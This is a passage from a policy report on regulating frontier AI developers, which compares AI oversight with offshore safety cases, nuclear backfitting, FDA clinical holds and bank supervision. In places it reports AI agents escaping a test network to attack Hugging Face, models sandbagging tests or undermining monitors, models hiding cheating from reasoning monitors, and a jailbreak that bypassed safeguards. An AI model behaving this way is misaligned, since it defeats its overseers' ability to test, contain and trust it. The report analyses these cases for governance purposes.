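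Acceptance means the regulator finds the argument adequate. The operator remains responsible for safety and must follow the procedures it described, revise the case when the installation changes substantially, and reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means adopting a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the operator has to justify leaving a precaution out.

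Reports of serious oil and gas leaks fell over the following years, and Britain has not had another disaster like Piper Alpha. Operators also made physical changes, such as adding valves to shut off pipelines, so the safety cases were not the only reason for the improvement. Accepted cases did not guarantee good practice. Between 2004 and 2007, the executive inspected nearly 100 installations and found that many operators had let safety equipment fall into poor condition.

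### The Nimrod that was safe on paper

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

The Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, harshly criticized that document in 2009. The document assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the fleet had flown for some 30 years, and was written to record this. It missed or misjudged the danger that fuel could reach the hot pipe. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. The ministry's independent adviser,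 QinetiQ, did not read the reports properly but still supported them.

Haddon-Cave called the result a paperwork exercise. He found the same faults in safety cases elsewhere. Consultants wrote them far from the people who operated the equipment, and their length hid the important hazards. He recommended short documents in plain language, written with the operators' help, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of reassurance.

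The ministry commissioned the Nimrod safety case, accepted it and flew the aircraft, whereas an oil company has to persuade a separate regulator that its offshore installation is safe. A separate regulator can also fail to read a thousand pages carefully, but it has less reason to want to approve the case.

The evidence in a safety case for AI may be unreliable because a model, unlike a fuel pipe, might behave differently when it is inspected. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that its developer suspects may be able to underperform deliberately on tests or undermine monitoring. A case for such a model would first have to show that the tests supporting it are trustworthy, which may be harder than the rest of the argument.

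### Making the regulator argue

American nuclear regulation puts much of the burden of argument on the regulator. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so its owner wants some assurance that the government will not keep requiring changes to a design it has approved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that a formal review before each backfit, or required change to an existing plant, ensures discipline, predictability and the best use of its own and the companies' resources.

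The rule is section 50.109 of the federal nuclear regulations. The July 2026 version, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, covers changes to a plant's equipment and design and to the "procedures or organization" needed to run it. A new regulation can trigger the rule, and so can a new interpretation of an old one by the commission's staff, including inspectors. The commission therefore cannot easily impose new demands through informal advice, the way bank examiners can.

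To require a backfit, the commission must normally show that the backfit would bring a "substantial increase" in public protection and that this increase justifies the costs. Its analysis has to consider the change in the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure to radiation, and the cost of shutting down the plant to do the work. It should also consider whether the added complexity could make the plant less safe.

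For example, suppose a plant has 20 years left to run, and a $15 million filter would halve its yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected saving is 0.000005 × 20 × $100 billion, or $10 million, so the filter fails the test. If the yearly chance of an accident is really 1 in 10,000, the saving is $100 million and the filter easily passes.

Three exceptions free the commission from this test. It can require a change that brings a plant into line with its licence, the rules or the company's own written commitments. It can require whatever is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and it can define or redefine what level of protection is adequate. NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* state that costs do not count when deciding whether a change falls under the compliance or adequate-protection exceptions. In 1987, a federal appeals court struck down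 an earlier version of the rule because it seemed to let cost affect what counted as adequate protection. The commission must still document its reasons for using an exception, though in an emergency it may act first and document them later.

The rule also ordinarily leaves the company free to choose its method when there are several ways to comply or to reach adequate protection. The commission may prescribe a method if necessary, and may then consider cost in choosing among those that meet the objective.

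### What the backfit rule blocks

Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argue that the test blocks precautions against rare disasters, because multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability gives a modest benefit. They cite the NRC's response to the Fukushima accident of 2011. The NRC's staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 American reactors similar in design to those at Fukushima. The staff estimated that the filters would cost more than the benefits they could price, but based their recommendation partly on benefits they could not price, such as having another barrier if their assumptions about an accident proved wrong. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not filters, and two years later they dropped the idea of requiring filters.

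The nuclear industry replied that plants could limit a release more cheaply by other means. If its estimates were right, the rule prevented a waste of money. Whether they were right depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe directly.

Companies can also use the rule to challenge how the commission classifies a requirement. NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes a requirement proposed as part of the post-Fukushima rules, under which plants would have to be able to estimate radiation doses from several sources at once. A commenter objected that the NRC had not shown this was necessary for adequate protection and therefore had to do a full analysis. The commission removed the requirement. In another case, the staff told Exelon in 2015 that two of its plants did not comply with the rules, although the staff had accepted the relevant analysis years before. Exelon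 appealed, and the agency withdrew the demand the next year. Without such appeals, a regulator could avoid the cost test whenever it changed its mind by classifying the change as a matter of compliance.

An executive order of May 2025 requires a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations (NRC, 2026). A final rule on reactor licensing and safety oversight is due in February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

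An AI regulator could usefully adopt the duty to give written reasons, the company's freedom to choose a method, and the permission to act first in an emergency. The cost test would work badly for AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of operation and the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that an AI agent sabotages its developer. Two honest experts' estimates might differ by a factor of 100, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the regulator could act.

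The case for protecting existing designs is also weaker in AI. A reactor's owner may have to cut through concrete to meet a new requirement. An AI developer trains new models every few months and can usually apply the requirement to the next one. The exception for adequate protection would be hard to use, because AI has no long record of licensing decisions to show what is adequate. A regulator could treat every demand as necessary for adequate protection, or a court could rule that none of them is.

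### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy, including within the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI applied the idea to an earlier stage, training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models complex in ways that engineers cannot easily foresee.

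The documentation would explain how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how sandboxes contain the model and how monitors watch it. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would receive enough access to check that the case is valid.

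The dissent addresses one of Haddon-Cave's complaints, because it gives somebody the job of looking for danger. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case. If a safety case had ruled out messages between agents, the team that noticed them in the server log in May would have known that they contradicted it.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The break-in happened during evaluations, so a case written for a training run would have had to cover those tests too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, goes further and describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. It adds that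 the company's advisory group and a board committee "may" review or oversee the decisions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but worries that they work by listing specific items. He argues that completing every item would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list covers the dangers its writers thought of, and a capable agent may find one they missed. The same could be said of any inspection checklist, but anyone who presents a safety case is claiming that the list is complete and should have to defend that claim.

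The biggest departure from the offshore model is that OpenAI's own leaders accept or reject the case. The company has been reluctant to give that decision to a government. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes a June proposal for a federal centre that would evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but not "approve or block" their deployment. In September, OpenAI proposed international safety standards but said they were not meant as a licensing or model approval system, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

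On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that developers across the industry show their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, as reported in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have.

### Methods that research overtakes

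In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments should begin with broad principles and close supervision, then write more detailed rules as practice matures. Under detailed rules, a developer knows when it has complied, competitors face the same demand, and an inspector does not need to win an argument with the company's best engineers. But governments can't write such rules until someone has found out which methods work.

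Legislators could easily make the mistake of requiring developers to penalise a model when its written reasoning mentions cheating. The requirement seems sensible, but the model may learn to leave cheating out of its reasoning and cheat anyway, and the monitor would then lose its best evidence. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that the automated graders that score a model in training not see its reasoning at all.

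Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. A developer that had run only a list of tests fixed by statute a year earlier would have missed the failures while complying with the law. The following month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A legislature may need years to make changes that a company can make in weeks.

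Even the threshold that determines which models a law covers can become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before it replied. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research or computing.

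OpenAI's November proposal may have a similar weakness. It would set capability limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and that developers' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, but this would help only if they measure what perplexity misses.

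Some methods are mature enough to prescribe now. The technology for storing agents' records so that neither staff nor agents can alter them is old, and investigators will need those records whatever the next model looks like. Containment methods are less settled, so it is better to require a result and have the developer show in a safety case that it has achieved it. Nobody knows a reliable method for alignment, so a regulator can do little more than require the developer's best argument and have others look for flaws in it. A regulator could also put detailed methods in guidance that it can revise in a few months, and let developers depart from them if they show that their alternative works at least as well.

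### The danger of marking one's own work

The strongest case for fixed methods is that broad duties let the company decide too much. Under California's law and the EU's code of practice, developers largely write the frameworks by which others judge them. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices align with both, using its existing framework as the foundation. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies check "their own homework" has a poor record in other industries. The perplexity figures OpenAI published to support its November proposal come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

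A New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, shows how a company can put a deadline ahead of a broad duty. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

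An executive who gave that reply could also sign a weak safety case. If the law had banned tests of hacking ability without a working monitor, the two employees could have pointed to it, and the executives would have had to break a rule rather than overrule an opinion. This is a good reason to have a few fixed rules, even crude ones. Developers could still comply in form only, for example by running a monitor that technically works but flags almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits, too, can become a checkbox exercise.

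David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and has since left the company, doubts that rules of any kind are enough. In an essay described in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argues that the problem is a culture of racing from one launch to the next. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Culture matters, as Haddon-Cave also concluded about the Nimrod, and although a legislature cannot order a company to be careful, it can decide whose approval the company needs.

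A safety case is less like self-marking if the developer does not control every part of it. The regulator could set the claim the developer must prove and the minimum evidence for it. For containment, this evidence might include an attack by outside evaluators using methods the developer has not seen. The developer would choose its safeguards and write the argument. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could help set the required evidence, but because the companies founded it, it would need independent members to be convincing.

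Someone outside the company would also need the power to reject the argument. In the North Sea, an operator cannot run an installation if the regulator rejects its safety case. An AI regulator with the same power over training runs could veto some of a developer's most expensive decisions.

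## The power to stop training or release

A regulator that rejects a safety case prevents work from starting. An overseer may also want to interrupt a training run or withdraw a model that millions of people use. All these orders override the company's decision to go ahead, and only taking over the company would intrude further. They differ in who bears the losses from a mistaken order and in how easily the overseer can reverse it.

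### Five kinds of stop

| Order | Example in AI | Who pays if the order was unnecessary | Whether the overseer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to license | A regulator rejects a model before release | The developer, and people who would have used the model | It can approve the model later, but the delay remains |
| Temporary hold | A release waits two weeks for more tests | Mainly the developer | Yes, quickly |
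| Cap on output | A developer may serve only 100 approved customers | The developer and the customers it turns away | Yes, in steps |
| Recall | A developer switches off a model in use | The developer, and customers who rely on the model | Yes, if the developer runs the model itself; nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |
| Halt to work in progress | A training run stops halfway | The developer | Usually, from a checkpoint; an interrupted repair may do lasting damage |

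The main reason to give an overseer the power to stop training or release is that much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company. When a regulator refuses to license a harmless model, few people ever learn what they missed, but customers complain immediately if they lose a model they already use. Officials who want to avoid blame may therefore refuse too readily before release and act too slowly afterwards.

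A stop also needs stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Suppose a stop costs $5 million a day, and the danger, if real, would cause $3 billion of damage. A three-day hold costs $15 million, so it is worth ordering if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the damage. An 18-day stop costs $90 million, so the chance must be above 3%. Weak evidence can justify a brief hold, but the overseer should have to produce better evidence to extend it.

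### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners to defend their computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

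After the government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company now needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order applied "until further notice", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

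Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

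By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

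### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed but said it preferred not to release models this way. It announced a general release for 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one.

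A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" and said the company needed no permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No law required OpenAI to wait, but Commerce had just forced its main rival to withdraw a product, so refusing to wait would have been risky. Later in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies would follow an executive order of 2 June because they now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). The order invites companies to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, which is officially voluntary.

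### The government's case and its critics

#### Legal basis

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that specific exports need a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China.

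Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either provision fits. The second provision concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends Fable 5 a question, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The government could reply that a rival can acquire part of the technology by training its own model on enough of the answers.

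In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible because some model answers might count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

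#### Stated reasons

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had provided evidence only verbally. Kessler later testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Officials had good reason not to publish instructions for defeating a safeguard, but they could have given them to Anthropic in confidence.

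On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its evidence. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to end the order. A company needs to know from the first day what would end an order, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a fix will be enough.

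#### Proportion

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the government turned to export controls reluctantly, after the company refused. If his account is accurate, officials tried a milder measure first.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine abilities. Every model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. This result is a strong argument against withdrawing this model alone, but Anthropic ran the tests itself. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

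Even if the danger was serious, an order about foreigners was poorly targeted. Americans can misuse a model too, and the shutdown took Fable 5 away from people who used it to protect software. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the order could also have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the repair. The government might instead have required the company to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model for a few days. This would have been imperfect, because the fault was partly in recognising such requests, but it would not have affected most customers.

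Some critics suspected a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later makes a purely personal motive less likely. But the government sent OpenAI a request before release and Anthropic a binding order after release, and it published no standard that would explain the difference.

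#### Appeal

Anthropic could apply for licences or negotiate. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so a lawsuit would have been difficult as well as slow. Kessler testified that the other departments that review licence applications did not have to formally approve this kind of letter.

Anthropic negotiated a settlement that went well beyond the reported flaw. The company's promises of early access and joint research may be good policy, and it says some of them continued existing work. But it made them while its newest product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An official who can stop a product indefinitely, without saying what would end the stop, can obtain concessions that no legislature has required.

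### When the FDA stops a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration can delay or suspend a drug trial by ordering a clinical hold. Section 312.42 of the federal drug regulations lists the permitted grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, unqualified researchers and too little information to judge the risk. The agency may also order a hold on a later-stage trial if its design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

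According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*, the agency tries to settle the problem with the company before imposing a clinical hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The head of the division that reviews the drug usually makes the decision. The agency can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The FDA has committed to answering within 30 days once the company has responded to every point.

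The FDA distinguishes a hold from advice and from permanent termination. Its comments on a trial are "solely advisory" unless a hold order accompanies them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). A drug company therefore knows which messages it must obey, whereas OpenAI could not be sure of this in June. To end a research programme permanently, the agency must normally propose this in writing and give the company 30 days to respond.

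The FDA can also make exceptions to a clinical hold. No new patients may receive the drug, and those already taking it usually have to stop. But NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) notes that the FDA may let them continue if the potential benefits outweigh the risks. This matters when stopping the drug could harm a patient more than the suspected side effect would.

The FDA's listed grounds and written reasons would have addressed several complaints about the Fable 5 order, but its 30-day deadline for giving those reasons would have been too long. The order lasted 18 days, so the department could have lifted it without ever explaining it. An AI developer would need written reasons within a few days. An AI overseer would also need to see the evidence before an emergency, as the FDA does. A drug company must submit its plan for a first trial and wait 30 days before starting, so the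 FDA's reviewers already know the drug when something goes wrong.

### The cap on Boeing's production

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators later found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without four bolts, and that the company had no record of the removal. The day after the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type until airlines could inspect them.

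The inspections covered aircraft already in service, but the FAA also had doubts about how Boeing was building new ones. On 24 January, it told Boeing that it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. This held production to 38 aircraft a month. A six-week audit found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts. The FAA gave the company 90 days to write a plan, then tracked measures such as hours of rework and parts shortages.

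Boeing produced far fewer aircraft than the FAA's limit of 38 a month for most of 2024, partly because it was fixing its production process and partly because of a strike. It reached the limit only in the middle of 2025. In October 2025, the FAA raised the limit to 42 after its inspectors had extensively reviewed the production lines. Its short announcement did not include the measurements, so outsiders had to trust the agency's judgement that quality had improved.

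Because the factory kept running, inspectors could watch it work and see whether repairs lasted. The FAA raised the limit by only four aircraft, so it could lower it again with little disruption if defects increased.

An AI overseer could similarly cap how many agents a developer runs at once, or how many customers can use a new model. The June releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 to approved partners worked roughly like this. A cap helps most when the danger grows with the amount of use, as with aircraft, where each plane from a badly run factory adds risk. It helps less against an agent that might escape, because a single escape can be enough to cause serious harm.

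### Proposals for stopping AI developers

Days before the Fable 5 letter arrived, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing for models above a computing threshold and a government power to block or withdraw them. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could act only on these risks, and the law would have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

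Anthropic cited the same principles when it objected to the June order. Its position is consistent, although a company finds it easier to support orders to stop in general than one against its own product. Amodei's proposal and the EU's power to withdraw a model from the market both concern release, so neither covers training or internal tests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, proposing an independent team inside each developer, with employee access and funded from a pool that all the developers pay into. The team could stop a training run above a set amount of computing, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. The person with the power to stop this work would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

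A contract could create this power before any legislature acts. The team could impose a short emergency stop, only the independent body could extend it, and the developer would have a right to a fast appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a developer ordered to halt years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.

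The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a proportionate response to certain incidents, up to shutting a model down. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the developer could go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill's deadlines suit AI better than the FDA's, but the Secretary could reject a request by ignoring it.

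### Expertise, politics and foreign rivals

The main technical question in the dispute over Fable 5 was how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. Kessler's bureau relied on another part of the department for such assessments. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would help officials explain their decisions, but companies should not be the only ones to write it.

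Officials need less expertise to order a stop than to decide when to lift it. They don't need to know how to repair a sandbox to see that agents have reached an outside computer. But before work resumes, somebody must judge whether the repair is good enough, and OpenAI's own engineers got that wrong in July. An overseer without the staff to make this judgement will either rely on the developer's word or leave the stop in place too long.

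Political misuse is harder to prevent. A law could require a finding from an independent tester before any stop longer than a few days, and make officials apply the same test to every model with the same ability. These rules would have forced the Commerce Department to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not other models. Moving the power to a private body, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would keep it out of the White House's control but leave it more open to influence from the companies.

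A supervisor can also show favouritism by not acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and someone else to review them.

Another objection is that foreign developers will continue while American ones wait. Anthropic's tests give this objection some support. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not met domestic safety rules, but he accepts that determined users would still find ways to use them.

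The objection is much weaker when the problem is how a developer handles its own model. If agents are breaking out of a company's test network, stopping them protects other people's computers whatever developers in China do. A developer would also lose little of its lead over rivals in a stop of a few days, but far more in a halt of many months meant to slow the whole field. For that reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up.

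### A halt that spares safety work

A halt can also interrupt the research that would make a model safer. An overseer might therefore order a developer to halt all work on the model except safety research, but the same experiment can serve both safety and commercial goals.

Suppose the model has learned to cheat on its tasks, and engineers want to train it further so that it stops. This is plainly safety work, but it is also a training run, and it would make the model a better product. Other engineers want to measure how well the model can break into computers with its safeguards off. This is also safety work, but this kind of test led to the July break-in. An exemption defined by purpose would permit both, and the developer would decide what counts as safety research.

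The AI Kill Switch Act shows how such wording can fail. A draft dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, would allow a shutdown only for incidents that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption would spare a developer whose model misbehaves harmlessly in a laboratory. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in structured tests when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and the company could dispute this while the attack continued.

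The overseer could instead define the exemption by what engineers physically do. It might forbid any change to the model's weights and any connection to an outside network, but allow engineers to run the model on sealed computers. Researchers could then study its internal workings and test it for deception. But they could not train it to stop cheating. If the developer used the model to monitor other agents, the order might also disable a working safeguard. And the developer could continue commercial work by using the sealed model to write code for its successor.

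The overseer could close these gaps by approving each experiment separately. It would have to decide which training method to permit, how long training could run and who could use the result. With dozens of requests a day, the overseer would be managing the developer's safety research, and every late decision would delay a repair.

A limit on computing power would spare the overseer some judgements about what counts as safety research. The overseer could let the developer use 5% of the halted run's computing power for any work it calls safety research. Over a 14-day halt, that would equal 0.7 days of normal training, so the developer would gain little by mislabelling commercial work. The limit would not make the experiments safe, because a single agent needs little computing power to escape. The overseer would still have to require sealed computers and records that agents cannot alter, and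 name in advance any monitor that must keep running. A repair that needed more than 5% would require separate permission.

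## When oversight improves safety work and when it impedes it

An overseer that never orders a halt can still slow safety research, because the engineers who answer its questions are often the ones who would otherwise be repairing monitors. The overseer can also show them faults they had missed. No one can measure which effect is larger, because there are too few frontier AI developers and they have hosted outsiders too briefly. Researchers studying workplaces and banks, by contrast, have been able to compare similar firms under more and less oversight.

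### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so comparing injuries before and after a visit overstates the effect of inspections. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency also inspected some randomly chosen employers in dangerous industries.

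Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions. Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

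The researchers found no harm to jobs or sales, but their sample was too small to rule it out. For sales, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. In testimony to Congress, Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms the agency had considered but not drawn, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

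Levine and his colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims rather than firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, so the number of logged injuries can rise while the true number falls. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled. An AI overseer should expect the same effect. If a developer reports twice as many incidents after evaluators arrive, it may simply be recording them more fully.

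Some faults at an AI developer, such as an agent with permissions it does not need or a queue of unread alerts, are about as easy to recognise as the hazards these inspectors look for, such as a saw without a guard. But the study does not show that inspectors spot dangers that no rule covers, or that they prevent rare disasters. A sample of 818 firms would have too few disasters to measure an effect on them. The firms also had only about 34 employees on average. Many of them probably had no safety specialist, so they had more to learn from an inspector than a company with its own safety researchers would.

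### Banks with more supervision

The Federal Reserve's twelve districts have kept the same boundaries since 1913, so a medium-sized bank can be one of the largest in its district while a similar bank elsewhere is not. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on the top banks in each district as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. The paper matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

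In the researchers' 2019 revision, the closely supervised banks had about 15 to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. Their earnings were also steadier, especially in downturns, and they did not grow significantly more slowly or earn less. The researchers estimated that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9 to 10% less volatile earnings.

It is less certain that the extra safety had no drawbacks. In 2016, Hirtle and colleagues reported that the lower risk came with correspondingly lower returns for shareholders, but this difference disappeared in the revision. Most of the earlier studies they cite found that tougher supervisory standards slow lending or make banks choosier about borrowers. All three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, although outsiders could not have obtained the confidential records of supervisors'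 hours that the study used.

The study offers little evidence about the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier AI developers, because they had no equivalent in another district and dropped out of the comparison. The researchers also could not see what supervisors did with their time. Among other things, they suggest that supervision gives a bank's own risk managers more influence over its decisions. If that is correct, the OpenAI employees who complained about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face break-in might have got a different answer had their executives expected a supervisor to ask about the same thing.

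### Savings banks without supervisors

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies a case in which supervision almost disappeared. In 1983, the regional body that supervised savings banks in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thirty-seven of its 48 supervision staff resigned rather than move. That left two field supervisors to cover almost 500 savings banks. Normal supervision took about two years to return, but the rules the banks had to follow did not change.

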